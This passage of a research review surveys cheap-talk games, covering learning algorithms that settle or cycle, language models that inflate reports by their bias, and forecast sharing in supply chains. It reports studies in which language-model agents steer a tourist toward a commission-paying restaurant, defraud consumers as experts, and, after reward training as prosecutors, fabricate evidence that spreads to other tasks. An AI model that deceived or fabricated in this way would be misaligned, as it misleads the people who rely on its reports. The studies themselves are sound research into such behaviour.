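Condorelli and Furlan suggest that their algorithms fit human behavior better than equilibrium theory does, because people also communicate slightly less than the most informative equilibrium allows. They cite Cai and Wang for this, but Cai and Wang found that people communicated more than predicted when the bias was large. The learning agents didn't do this, possibly because they started from random estimates, whereas people start from the literal meaning of words.

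The main results held when Condorelli and Furlan changed the number of states to three or nine, gave the sender extra messages, or replaced squared losses with absolute or fourth-power losses. When they lowered the temperature more slowly, so that the agents experimented for longer, play came closer to the most informative equilibrium.

In one variation, where low states were more likely than high ones, the receiver ended up with less than its babbling payoff, while the sender got more than its own. This can't happen in an exact equilibrium, because a receiver can always ignore the messages and take the action that is best on average. Condorelli and Furlan have no convincing explanation, but they suspect that it happens because several actions can be equally good for the receiver. Such ties wouldn't lower the receiver's payoff by themselves, but they might keep the agents from settling on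 an equilibrium. Noukhovitch and colleagues stress the difference between communication and manipulation, and this result looks more like manipulation, because the receiver would be better off not listening. Cai and Wang's human receivers also lost money by listening.

### When the receiver responds at once

In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) gave the receiver a large advantage. It always knows the sender's current rule for choosing messages and immediately plays the best response, while the sender is a learning algorithm like the one above. They have in mind a platform such as Airbnb, whose algorithm suggests prices to many hosts. Each host understands how the suggestions work but is too small to influence what the algorithm learns.

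Their sender also picks a message at random, instead of by softmax, with a small fixed probability (0.001 in the simulations), so it never stops experimenting completely. The receiver can't tell these random messages from deliberate ones.

Suppose first that there is no bias and the sender starts by babbling. By chance, it sends one message slightly more often in some state. The receiver learns to move its action slightly towards that state when it gets the message. The sender then earns a little more reward from using the message in that state, so it uses it more often there, which moves the receiver's action further. In other states the sender learns to avoid that message. Babbling therefore breaks down. In the three-action game above, a partner's random choices made the best action look bad, but here even a weak accidental link between state and message increases rewards.

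Calvano and colleagues prove that when interests are identical, the sender can settle only on rules with three properties. Each message covers a group of consecutive states. The middle state has its own message, because the receiver responds to an unused message by choosing 1/2, which is what a sender in the middle state wants. Neighboring groups differ in size by at most one state, since otherwise a sender at the edge of the larger group would prefer to join the smaller one.

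These properties limit how bad the outcome can be. With 21 states, the least informative rule that satisfies them has groups of 4, 3, 2, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4 states. If a message covers N states, the receiver's average squared error is (N² − 1)/12, measured in steps between states, and the sender uses that message with probability N/21. The fraction of the babbling loss that remains is therefore the sum of N³ − N over all groups, divided by 21³ − 21. This is 180/9,240, or just under 2%, so the agents get at least 98% of the gain from full revelation. In 1,000 simulations that started from babbling, they got between 98.0% and 99.5% of it.

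No run reached 100%, even among those that started from full revelation. The cause is experimentation. Suppose the sender tells the truth 80% of the time and sends a random message otherwise, as it might early in training. When the receiver hears "0.1", it allows for the chance that the message is random and chooses 0.18. A sender in state 0.1 does better by saying "0", which leads the receiver to choose exactly 0.1. So even without a bias, the sender learns to describe states as more extreme than they are, and states near the ends of the range come to share messages. When Calvano and colleagues lowered the temperature very slowly, the sender nearly always ended up revealing everything.

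### Messages that never settle

Calvano and colleagues prove that if the learning sender keeps experimenting a little, it can't settle on any of Crawford and Sobel's equilibria once the bias is too large for full revelation. With K evenly spaced states, that means a bias above 1/(2(K − 1)). The sender could settle only on something close to an equilibrium, so it never settles.

The proof relies on the sender having more messages than it needs. An equilibrium with a bias this large groups some states together, so there are fewer groups than messages. Either some messages go unused, or the sender uses several with the same meaning.

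One case that Calvano and colleagues simulated has 21 states and a bias of 0.1. In one equilibrium, the sender reports only whether the state is at most 0.3 or at least 0.35, and the receiver chooses 0.15 or 0.675 accordingly. The sender uses any other message only when experimenting at random, so that message carries no information about the state and the receiver responds with 0.5. A sender in state 0.4 wants 0.5 but has been getting 0.675, so it adopts the unused message once it discovers it. Senders in states from 0.25 to 0.45 have a reason to do the same, so the equilibrium breaks down.

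Having several messages with the same meaning doesn't help. If one of them happens to be sent slightly more often in the higher states of its group, the receiver responds to it with a slightly higher action. Senders in the higher states then use it more and senders in the lower states use it less, until the messages no longer mean the same thing.

In the simulations, the sender's rule for choosing messages cycled. States above a cutoff shared one or more stable messages. Below the cutoff, the sender's messages identified almost every state at any given moment, but the messages used for each state kept changing.

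A simplified version of the cycle, again with a bias of 0.1, begins with each low state having its own message:

1. A sender in state 0 wants an action of 0.1, so it learns to copy the message for state 0.1.
2. That message now comes from both states, and the receiver lowers its response to 0.05.
3. A sender in state 0.1 wants 0.2, so it gives up the spoiled message and copies a higher state. Senders further up do the same in turn.
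4. Only random experiments still produce the old message for state 0. The receiver learns nothing from it and responds with 0.5.
5. A sender in state 0.4 wants 0.5 and adopts it, so the message that once meant 0 now means 0.4.
6. Senders in lower states begin to copy this message, its meaning sinks again, and the cycle repeats.

Calvano and colleagues call this pattern an escalator. On average, it left both agents better off than the best equilibrium would have. In an equilibrium, the sender has already used every opportunity to exaggerate, and its messages distinguish only coarse groups. The learning sender also exaggerates whenever it benefits from doing so, but it discovers these opportunities gradually and the receiver reinterprets the messages at once, so most of the detail gets through.

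The proof that play never settles covers every bias above the threshold, including those where babbling is the only equilibrium. The finding that the changing messages are highly informative comes from simulations at biases of 0.1 and 0.2, where some communication is possible in equilibrium anyway. This finding also depends on a receiver that keeps updating its interpretation of the messages, because one that learned the code only once would soon misread them.

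Calvano and colleagues found the same patterns of learning when messages had a natural meaning, either because the sender received a small penalty for naming a state other than the true one or because some receivers took every message at face value. In these versions, the sender came to use the messages with their natural meaning.

Lowering the temperature very slowly led to full revelation when interests were identical, but it made the final cycle worse for the sender when the sender had a bias. A designer who doesn't know whether users share the algorithm's goals therefore can't simply choose the slowest schedule.

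### Why do the two results differ?

Both studies use simple table-based learners in nearly the same game, but the learners reach equilibrium in one study and keep changing indefinitely in the other. The setups differ in three main ways.

| | Condorelli and Furlan | Calvano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| States | 6, with checks at 3 and 9 | 21 |
| Receiver | Learns at the same rate as the sender | Plays its best response at once |
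| Experimentation | Dies out | Continues at a low level |
| Play with a bias | Settles near an equilibrium | Cycles |

The number of states can't explain the difference. With six states, the threshold in the proof by Calvano and colleagues is 0.1, and Condorelli and Furlan found that play settled at biases well above that. The incentive that breaks up equilibria would also exist with six states. For example, at a bias of 0.12, a sender in state 0.4 wants an action of 0.52 but gets 0.3 in the three-group equilibrium, so it would switch to an unused message if that message led to an action of 0.5.

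Condorelli and Furlan, however, report that when the sender in their simulations had more messages than it needed, it learned to avoid the extra ones, and the receiver's responses gave it no reason to go back to them. This is partly because the agents eventually stop experimenting. Once the sender stops trying a message, neither agent updates its estimates for that message, so a response that happens to be unattractive stays that way. In the other study, the sender keeps sending every message occasionally, with equal probability in every state, so the receiver always treats an otherwise unused message as uninformative.

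How fast the receiver learns may also matter. Calvano and colleagues show that their results still hold when the receiver has to learn, provided it learns much faster than the sender. Their proof doesn't cover agents that learn at the same rate. They conjecture that messages would be less informative if the receiver learned more slowly than the sender, because the sender would be responding to behavior that the receiver was about to change. The cycles might then grow more extreme or collapse into babbling.

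Longer experimentation brought Condorelli and Furlan's agents closer to the best equilibrium but left the biased sender of Calvano and colleagues worse off. The number of states probably doesn't explain this difference either, but the comparison can't separate the effect of the receiver's speed from that of permanent experimentation, because the studies differ in both. A direct test would keep Condorelli and Furlan's two learners and add a small, permanent chance of random messages. If play began to cycle, permanent experimentation would be enough to explain the difference. If play still settled, the receiver's speed would be the more likely cause.

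Until someone runs that test, we can't predict from the bias alone how much two learning agents will reveal to each other. The amount also depends on how often each agent updates and whether the sender keeps experimenting after training.

### Fixed receivers and committed senders

Some studies with learning agents change the game enough that the theory of cheap talk no longer applies. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a language model as the sender, while the receiver, also a language model, stays fixed. The sender therefore faces an ordinary decision problem and can learn whatever works on that particular receiver. If the receiver took reports at face value, for example, the sender would learn to add its bias to every report. The receiver would never learn to subtract that bias, so the outcome needn't be an equilibrium.

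In other studies, the sender commits in advance. *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) simulates a professor who recommends students to a recruiter. One student in three is strong. The recruiter gains 1 by hiring a strong student and loses 1 by hiring a weak one, while the professor gains 1 whenever the recruiter hires anyone.

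If the professor's recommendations were cheap talk, they would fail for the same reason as a forecast from a buyer that always wants more capacity. The recruiter would lose 1/3 on average by hiring a random student, so it would hire nobody. But Sreenivas and Larson's professor fixes a policy for 50 students at a time, and the recruiter can see it. The professor's best policy is to recommend every strong student and half of the weak ones, which makes the recruiter just willing to hire any recommended student.

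The learning professor came close to this. One of the two policies it settled on recommended every strong student and 45% of the weak ones. The other recommended no strong students and 55% of the weak ones, so not being recommended became the good sign. This reversed code is just as informative to a recruiter who knows the policy. The professor earned 0.54 on average and the recruiter 0.06, while both would have earned nothing from cheap talk.

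### How hard is it to find a good equilibrium?

In Crawford and Sobel's game with equally likely states and squared losses, a short formula gives the best equilibrium. Other games may have no such formula. In *Algorithmic Cheap Talk*, Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2024) considered games with finitely many states and actions and any payoffs. Babbling is trivial to find in every such game, so they asked how hard it is to find a better equilibrium.

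Finding the best equilibrium for the sender is provably NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that computer scientists believe have none. Getting within a certain small distance of the best is just as hard, and so is finding the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. It is even hard to decide whether any equilibrium gives the sender more than babbling does, or whether any gives the receiver more.

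This limits what any learning algorithm can guarantee, because one that quickly led agents to a nearly optimal equilibrium in every cheap-talk game would also solve these hard problems. The good results in the simulations above come from games where states and actions lie on a line and both agents want higher actions in higher states.

The proof turns a logic puzzle into a cheap-talk game. The puzzle asks how many variables in a formula can be set to true or false without violating any of its conditions. The states of the game stand for the variables and conditions, and the sender's payoff in the best equilibrium gives the answer. If the sender could commit to a reporting rule, standard linear programming would solve its problem quickly. Without commitment, each message must also be the sender's best choice in every state where the sender uses it, and the sender can use only messages that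 the receiver already knows how to interpret. Babichenko and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the combination of these two restrictions.

Babichenko and colleagues give fast methods for solving this problem when the number of states is fixed, with any number of actions, or when the receiver has only two actions, with any number of states. The second case covers a supplier's agent that only has to accept or reject an order.

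An equilibrium that is easy to compute can still be impossible for a simple learner to reach. Babichenko and colleagues give an example with two equally likely states and four actions. The sender gets 0 from babbling and 1/2 in its best equilibrium, and it could get 1 if it could commit. The best equilibrium uses two messages, and the sender is indifferent between them in both states. But it must send one three times as often as the other in one state, and do the reverse in the other state. Calvano and colleagues note that a softmax learner sends messages equally often when it values them equally, so it can't do this. The receiver would then get each message equally often in both states and learn nothing.

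## What do language models report when their interests differ from the receiver's?

When Hasani Balyani and colleagues had eight language models play the sender in Crawford and Sobel's game, the models mostly reported the state plus their own bias. These numbers were false if read as the state itself, but a receiver that knew how the models reported could recover the state almost exactly. The models therefore revealed far more information than the most informative equilibrium allows. Training a model to persuade its receiver can change how it reports, and in one experiment the trained models learned to invent facts.

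A language model has already learned what words and numbers mean when the game begins, whereas the table-based learners had to build a code from rewards.

### Eight models and five biases

In each call, Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave a model the state to six decimal places, its bias and a description of what the sender wanted, and asked for one short message with no explanation. All states were equally likely and losses were squared, so the formula for the intervals applies exactly. The biases were 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12. For the four positive biases, the most informative equilibria have seven, four, three and two intervals. Every model saw the same 200 states at every bias.

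The main experiment used three prompts. The first was neutral and gave both sides' payoff formulas. The second told the model to maximize its own payoff and described in words what each side wanted. The third cast the model as an advisor, stressed accuracy and honesty, and gave only the sender's formula. The payoffs were the same under all three prompts, so the equilibria were also the same.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues originally planned 12,000 calls to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B. They then added four reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3. With two further prompts, the total came to 39,569 calls. Llama broke the required format in 16.4% of its messages, so the averages below exclude it.

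A statistical program called a decoder, rather than a second agent, estimated the state from each message. It learned how messages related to states from four-fifths of the data, estimated the states behind the remaining fifth, and repeated this until it had covered every message. The decoder therefore stands in for a calibrated receiver.

The table compares the results with the most informative equilibrium. Information is the normalised mutual information between states and actions, each sorted into 20 equal ranges.

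| Bias | Information, models | Information, equilibrium | Sender's loss, models (median) | Sender's loss, equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.996 | 1.000 | – | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.960 | 0.529 | 0.0001 | 0.0034 |
| 0.04 | 0.907 | 0.327 | 0.0016 | 0.0148 |
| 0.08 | 0.852 | 0.221 | 0.0075 | 0.0327 |
| 0.12 | 0.815 | 0.183 | 0.0163 | 0.0496 |

The messages carried less information as the bias rose, as Crawford and Sobel predict, but at a bias of 0.12 they still carried about 4.5 times as much as the equilibrium allows. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues fitted a line to the reported numbers as a function of the true state ω, its slope was almost exactly one and its intercept was the bias b. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of ω + b. People also reveal more than predicted when interests differ widely, but their exaggeration is much less regular than the models'.

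Adding a constant doesn't remove information, so this rule alone can't explain the fall from 0.996 to 0.815. If senders never report a number above 1, every state above 0.88 produces the same message at a bias of 0.12, but that would only lower the measure to about 0.96. The rest must come from departures from the rule or from small decoding errors that put an estimate in the wrong range. These errors add very little to a calibrated receiver's loss. The sender's median loss of 0.0163 is only 0.0019 above b², which suggests an average squared error of about 0.002 for the receiver, compared with 0.035 in equilibrium.

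The prompt's wording made almost no difference. The fitted line covers all three prompts together, so the models inflated their numbers even when the prompt described honesty as important.

There are at least two possible explanations for why models report ω + b. This is the best report for a sender that expects the receiver to believe it, and models may choose it for that reason, like the people at level 1 in the experiments with human senders. But every prompt also indicates, in words or in a formula, that the sender's favorite action is ω + b, so a model may just give that action as its answer without taking the receiver into account.

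### Can the models find the equilibrium?

To find out whether the models could play the equilibrium, Hasani Balyani and colleagues told each one how many intervals the equilibrium has and that the sender reveals only which interval contains the state. The model still had to work out the boundaries. With a bias of 0.04 and a state of 0.3, for example, the right answer is that the state is between 0.18 and 0.51.

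A model might succeed by computing the boundaries or by producing as many intervals as the prompt mentions. To distinguish the two, a control prompt gave a number that was too high by two. At a bias of 0.12, it asked for four intervals, which are possible only if the bias is below 1/24. Computing the boundaries in this case gives the lowest interval a negative length. The table shows the share of messages that named an interval from the true equilibrium, with the range across the four positive biases.

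| Model | Right number in the prompt | Wrong number in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84–99% | 9–35% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65–80% | 0–2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27–64% | 0–1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 20–45% | 0–1% |
| The four other models | 0.5% at most | 0% |

All four reasoning models stated the exact equilibrium intervals at least some of the time, and the other four models almost never did. Gemini 3.5 Flash also sometimes ignored the wrong number and gave the true intervals, which is good evidence that it checked whether the number was possible.

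The control is less conclusive for the other reasoning models. When given the wrong number, GPT-5.5 usually answered with a label such as "Interval 9". It may produce a division to match any number it reads, or it may work out the boundaries and still follow the prompt. The control also can't show whether a model derived the boundaries or remembered them. The formula is standard, so the models have very likely seen it in training.

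None of the reasoning models used the equilibrium intervals without the hint, though they seem to have understood the payoffs. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues asked for each side's best action in a given state, the reasoning models got both right in 41 of 45 cases. The other models did so in 39 of 60, and Llama made most of their errors. So whether a model can play the equilibrium has to be tested separately from whether it does so unprompted.

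### How a decoding error reversed the result

The original decoder misread messages in the hint experiment, so at first even the reasoning models seemed unable to state the equilibrium. It took the first number in each message and fitted a single straight line from those numbers to the states. This works well when every message is a bare number such as "0.52". But with the hint, it read "Interval 7" as 7 and "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]" as 0.51, and no single line can fit both.

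At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 named an exact equilibrium interval in 80% of its messages, but the decoder found only two intervals instead of seven and estimated the information at 0.170. Hasani Balyani and colleagues then wrote a decoder that handles each type of message separately. It replaces a stated interval with its midpoint, converts a bare number with a fitted line, and replaces a label with the average state in which the model used it. This decoder found six intervals and estimated the information at 0.540, close to the equilibrium value of 0.529.

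They also added a check that involves no fitting. A program extracts the interval from the text and checks whether its ends match the equilibrium boundaries to within 0.005 and whether the state lies inside it. The percentages in the table above come from this check.

Two other errors could have made the messages seem less informative than they were. A decoder that relied on embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, couldn't recover the value of a message like "0.0592", so nearly full revelation looked like babbling. The original method for counting intervals also penalized each extra interval so heavily that it could never find more than two. Both errors show that how informative a message seems depends on what its reader can decode. An AI agent that misreads another agent's format would lose information in the same way.

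### What an inflated number costs

Suppose the bias is 0.12 and the state is 0.40, and the sender reports their sum, 0.52. A calibrated receiver corrects for the bias and chooses 0.40, which is best for the receiver. A face-value receiver chooses 0.52, which is best for the sender. The table gives the average losses over all states.

| Sender's report | Receiver | Receiver's loss | Sender's loss |
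|---|---|---|---|
| ω + 0.12 | Calibrated | 0 | 0.0144 |
| ω + 0.12 | Face-value | 0.0144 | 0 |
| ω | Face-value | 0 | 0.0144 |
| One of the two equilibrium intervals | Calibrated | 0.0352 | 0.0496 |
| Babbling | Ignores the report | 0.0833 | 0.0977 |

The losses for a receiver that hears ω + 0.12 and takes it at face value were calculated without the upper limit of 1. If reports and actions cannot exceed 1, the receiver loses about 0.0132 and the sender about 0.0006.

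Both agents do better when the sender inflates its number than they do in the equilibrium, whichever kind of receiver the sender meets. Even a receiver that takes the number at face value loses less than half as much as it would in the equilibrium, because its decision is never off by more than 0.12, while the upper equilibrium interval covers almost three-quarters of the range. A receiver that follows the sender's number in effect delegates the decision to the sender, and delegation works better than cheap talk for any bias below 1/4.

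The models that followed the hint therefore did worse, and the hint raised the sender's own loss in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and bias that Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested. They conclude that a sender in their test had no reason to be vague, and that their results don't show what models would do when vagueness benefits the sender.

This has to do with the decoder, which learns from the sender's messages after the sender has sent them all and so removes whatever constant the sender adds. The sender is in the same position as one that has committed to a reporting rule, and with these payoffs such a sender does best by revealing everything. In Crawford and Sobel's game, by contrast, the receiver's response to each message is fixed when the sender considers changing its message. A receiver that always subtracts 0.12 then gives the sender a reason to add 0.24, an incentive the models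 never face in the benchmark.

In a mixed population, receivers that understand the sender can make things worse for those that don't. Suppose half the receivers take the sender's numbers at face value and the other half know the sender's rule, ignoring the upper limit on the state. If the sender adds 0.12, the half that know the rule subtract it, so the sender gains by adding a little more. A sender that learns from its payoffs will keep increasing the amount until it adds 0.24. At that point, face-value receivers go 0.12 beyond what the sender wants and the others stop 0.12 short of it, so the sender has no reason to change its number. Each face-value receiver now loses 0.0576, four times as much as when the sender added 0.12.

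More generally, if a share q of receivers believe the number they are given, the sender adds b/q to the true state. *Competition in Costly Talk* (2021) mentions a 2007 model with a similar result, in which the sender misreports every state but the receiver can still work out the true one. That model has no upper limit on the state. With a limit, senders in high states would run out of larger numbers to report.

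### Is an inflated number truthful?

The benchmark measures the information in the models' messages, not whether the messages are true. The models usually sent a bare number, such as "0.52", to a receiver that was about to choose an action between 0 and 1. If "0.52" means "the state is 0.52", it is false when the state is 0.40. But it could equally mean "choose 0.52", which is advice and is neither true nor false. To test truthfulness, a researcher would have to ask for a full sentence about the state.

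The hint made the reasoning models' reports more truthful but less informative. When a model correctly reports that the state is between 0.26 and 1, the receiver learns much less than it would have from the inflated number, so a calibrated receiver would prefer the inflated numbers.

*Truth and Deception* (2026) separates the two concerns. In its model, the sender gains when the receiver's belief is higher and may face two costs. The lying cost rises with the square of the distance between the report and what the sender knows, with an allowance for imprecise language. The deception cost rises with the square of the distance between what the receiver believes after the report and what the sender believes. The table applies these distances to a state of 0.40.

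| Report | Receiver | Receiver believes | Distance that counts as lying | Distance that counts as deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The state is 0.52" | Subtracts 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0 |
| "The state is 0.52" | Face-value | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| "The state is 0.40" | Subtracts 0.12 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.12 |
| "The state is 0.40" | Face-value | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

If the receiver expects inflated numbers and corrects for them, an agent has to send a false number to avoid misleading it. An honest newcomer that reported its true state to agents that all inflate would lead them to underestimate that state. Constant inflation is therefore harmless only if the receiver knows how large it is, and a receiver that doesn't know the sender's bias can't work that out.

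### When the receiver doesn't know the bias

In the benchmark, the decoder learned from many messages sent by one model at one known bias. A receiver dealing with an unfamiliar sender has no such record. Suppose it hears "0.52" and thinks the sender is equally likely to report the state itself or to add 0.12. The state is then equally likely to be 0.52 or 0.40, and the receiver's best choice is 0.46. That is too low if the sender was honest, so even a sender that wants exactly what the receiver wants has a reason to exaggerate.

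*An Analysis of Stock Recommendations* (Morgan and Stocken, 2003) shows that any uncertainty about a stock analyst's incentives makes it impossible for the analyst to fully reveal what they know. In equilibrium, analysts instead report broad categories, like the ratings that brokerages use. Under certain conditions, an analyst whose interests match the investor's can credibly report bad news, but never good news.

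The supply example shows why. Suppose there is a 75% chance that the buyer's agent is aligned, meaning it wants the capacity that is best for the supplier, and a 25% chance that it is biased, meaning it wants as much capacity as possible. In one equilibrium, an aligned agent reports its exact forecast if the forecast is below about 67 units and otherwise says "high". A biased agent always says "high". When the message is "high", the forecast therefore also averages about 67 units, so the supplier's agent builds that much capacity.

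An aligned buyer's agent with a forecast of 20 can say so, and the supplier's agent will believe it because a biased buyer's agent would never claim so little. If the forecast is 90, the aligned agent can't get more than 67 units, because every biased agent would also send any message that led the supplier's agent to build more. If the chance of alignment fell to 50%, the supplier's agent would build only about 59 units after receiving the message "high".

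Blanes i Vidal (2003) models an investor who suspects that an analyst is biased towards optimism. In the model, the investor reacts more strongly to bad news than to good, and this difference grows with the suspicion. Blanes i Vidal found support for both predictions in a large database of earnings forecasts.

Uncertainty about bias can also distort the advice of unbiased experts. In an experiment by Chung and Harbaugh, an expert recommended one of two options, such as two products, and the customer could reject both. When customers weren't sure whether the expert favored one option, biased experts lied more, and unbiased experts pushed the option a biased expert wouldn't favor because customers were more likely to believe that advice.

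In the example with a 75% chance of alignment, requiring the sender to disclose any bias would reduce the supplier's average squared error from about 370 to 208. An aligned agent could then report everything, although a biased one could convey nothing.

But Li and Madarasz (2008), in *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, find many cases where both sides do better if the bias stays hidden. Suppose the buyer's agent is equally likely to want 25 units more than the supplier or 25 units fewer. If the supplier's agent knows which, the bias is a quarter of the range, so the report conveys nothing and the average squared error is 833. If it doesn't know, "low" and "high" can both be informative:

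- An agent that wants more capacity says "high" if its forecast is above 25.
- An agent that wants less says "high" only if its forecast is above 75.
- The supplier's agent builds about 31 units after "low" and 69 after "high".

The supplier's average squared error is then about 482, and the buyer's average loss falls from about 1,458 to 638. The supplier's agent can't tell which way to correct the report, so it makes no correction, and the buyer's agent has less reason to exaggerate.

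### When the receiver is a language model

Tests with language models on both sides suggest that receivers often fail to consider the sender's incentives. In *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions*, Pham (2025) had one model recommend a restaurant to another playing a tourist who wanted authentic food. The sender could earn a commission by recommending a more commercial restaurant. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, all now well behind the newest ones.

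With no instruction to deceive, the models differed widely in how often they tried to steer the tourist to the restaurant that paid them. These attempts usually succeeded. A tourist who knew about the commission would have had no reason to listen, since the sender gains from the same recommendation whatever the truth is. But in some versions Pham designed the tourist to trust the sender fully, so the successes there are weak evidence of how wary a language model would otherwise be.

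In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026), receivers have a better chance to protect themselves. Four GPT-5.1 agents play experts, such as repairers or doctors, and four play consumers. Each consumer has a big or a small problem with equal probability, and only the expert knows which. A cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and solves only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and solves both. A solved problem is worth 10 to the consumer. Experts announce their prices before consumers choose whom to visit.

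In one version, the consumer can verify which treatment it receives, so the expert must charge the matching price. The consumer can then infer the expert's bias from the prices. If an expert charges 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one, it earns 1 either way and has no reason to lie about the problem. If it charges 3 and 6, it earns 1 on the cheap treatment and nothing on the expensive one, so a selfish expert always provides the cheap one. The consumer's expected payoff is 5 when the prices are 3 and 7, but only 2 when they are 3 and 6.

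Erlei and Meub found that GPT-5.1 consumers looked at how low the prices were rather than at the expert's profit on each treatment. In one-off markets, many consumers stayed out of the market unless experts had to solve the problem or were instructed to care about total welfare. Over 16 rounds, competition pushed prices down and most consumers took part, but the experts kept cheating them.

Experts without a stated objective aimed to defraud consumers, as did those told to be selfish. Experts told to care about equality or total welfare hardly ever did so in the one-off markets. These results are compatible with the benchmark, where the prompts made little difference, because the benchmark's honesty prompt left the sender's payoff unchanged. Erlei and Meub changed what the expert was trying to achieve, which amounts to changing its bias.

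Agents may also differ in whether they treat a message as binding on the speaker. *When Agents Lie* tested models including GPT-5.2 and Llama-4-Maverick in games where each agent announces its next move. In mixed groups, some models treated the announcements as commitments and others as cheap talk. This produced payoff gaps of up to 5 points that lasted through all ten rounds.

Findings about how models announce their planned moves may not hold for how they report private facts. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, found that four small open models switched moves far less often when they could announce their intentions, but neither player in those games had private facts to report.

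### Models trained on the sender's payoff

None of the models above were trained on the game's payoffs. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, did train models this way, using historical criminal trials at the Old Bailey in London. The sender plays the prosecutor and has a fixed list of evidence. The receiver plays a juror and gives a probability of conviction after each of three rounds. They trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, as senders and kept the receiver, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, fixed.

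The prosecutor's reward was the rise in the juror's estimated probability of guilt, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. The prosecutor therefore benefits from a conviction whatever the evidence, like a buyer that always benefits from more capacity. A calibrated juror that couldn't check the prosecutor's claims would ignore them.

The actual juror was easy to persuade. With a skeptical juror, whose belief in guilt started at 0.1, the average increase in that belief grew over 100 training steps from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller prosecutor model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one. Both trained models thus brought the juror almost to certainty. They also made more than six fabricated claims per trial to this juror, up from about one before training. Although they had trained only on trials, they also fabricated more when they sold houses or gave nutrition advice.

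Wei and colleagues then examined which strategies were associated with large changes in the juror's belief, after controlling for differences between cases, models and prompts. False information and misrepresentation had some of the strongest associations, but so did some legitimate strategies, such as logical argument. The reward doesn't distinguish between the two kinds, so training can reinforce either. One weakness of the study is that the same model acted as the juror and judged which claims were fabricated.

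The juror also never learned from being misled. If it had found out how often the prosecutor invented evidence, it could have started to trust the prosecutor's evidence less, and the same training might then have led the prosecutor to send very different messages.

The trained prosecutors' fabrications are also hard to classify, because whether a report is truthful depends on what the sender knows. Wei and colleagues asked the models whether the models' own fabricated claims were true, either as a separate question or in the middle of the trial. Later versions of a model accepted more of the same false claims than earlier versions did, and models made more mistakes while still playing the prosecutor. So some fabrications were lies, and others were errors the sender didn't recognize. Training the models to detect fabrications better didn't reliably make them persuade more honestly.

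## Do AI agents in a supply chain share forecasts and stock levels truthfully?

When language models play a buyer that would gain by exaggerating its forecast, their reports still rise and fall with the true forecast, and at least one model reports it almost exactly. Models playing the supplier don't always use these reports well. It is less clear whether agents share less information as their conflict of interest grows, because most experiments keep that conflict fixed or give the sender no chance to misreport.

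### Language models repeat the forecast-sharing experiment

*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) tested whether language models could stand in for people in nine published experiments on business decisions. One was from *Trust in Forecast Information Sharing*, in which standard theory predicts that reports will carry no information but people cooperate anyway. Zhang and colleagues ran only the version with high capacity costs and high demand uncertainty, which Leider and colleagues had repeated with people in Michigan and at Cornell.

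The experiment covered eleven models: DeepSeek-V3, three GPT models, three Llama models and four Qwen models. For each model, 40 simulated manufacturers and 40 simulated suppliers played 30 rounds. Their prompts contained an instruction to maximize profit and the history of earlier rounds. The range of forecasts and the supplier's costs and earnings were the same as in the human replications. The manufacturer, which is the buyer, earned 25 on each unit sold. Actual demand could differ from the manufacturer's forecast by up to 75 units.

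These payoffs give the manufacturer a strong incentive to exaggerate demand. If expected demand is 250 and the supplier believes every report, reporting 400 raises the manufacturer's average profit from 5,050 to 6,250 and turns the supplier's average profit of 2,850 into a loss of 2,550.

The table compares seven of the models with the people in the two replications. The last column is the product of the previous two and shows how much capacity changes when the true forecast rises by one unit. This change would be 1 if the supplier knew the forecast exactly and 0 under babbling.

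| Players | Report, per unit of forecast | Capacity, per unit of report | Capacity, per unit of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, Michigan | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| People, Cornell | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Qwen-72B | 0.87 | 0.63 or 0.72 | 0.55 or 0.63 |
| Llama-70B | 0.96 | 0.40 or 0.62 | 0.38 or 0.60 |
| Qwen-32B | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
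| GPT-3.5 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Llama-3B | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Zhang and colleagues give two different figures for the suppliers played by Qwen-72B and Llama-70B, so the table shows both. With either figure, capacity decisions reflected more of the information about demand when two copies of Qwen-72B played than when two people did.

All eleven models sent higher reports when their forecasts were higher, and all except Llama-3B built significantly more capacity after higher reports. So the models, like people, revealed more than the theory predicts. The three larger open models followed their forecasts more closely than people did, and the GPT models followed theirs less closely.

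### Were the reports true?

These figures don't show whether the reports were true, since a manufacturer that added 50 units to every forecast would also score a perfect 1 in the first column. For Qwen-72B, Zhang and colleagues also plotted each report against the forecast behind it. The points cluster around the line where the two are equal, so the model's reports were close to literally true, even though it could have earned more by exaggerating.

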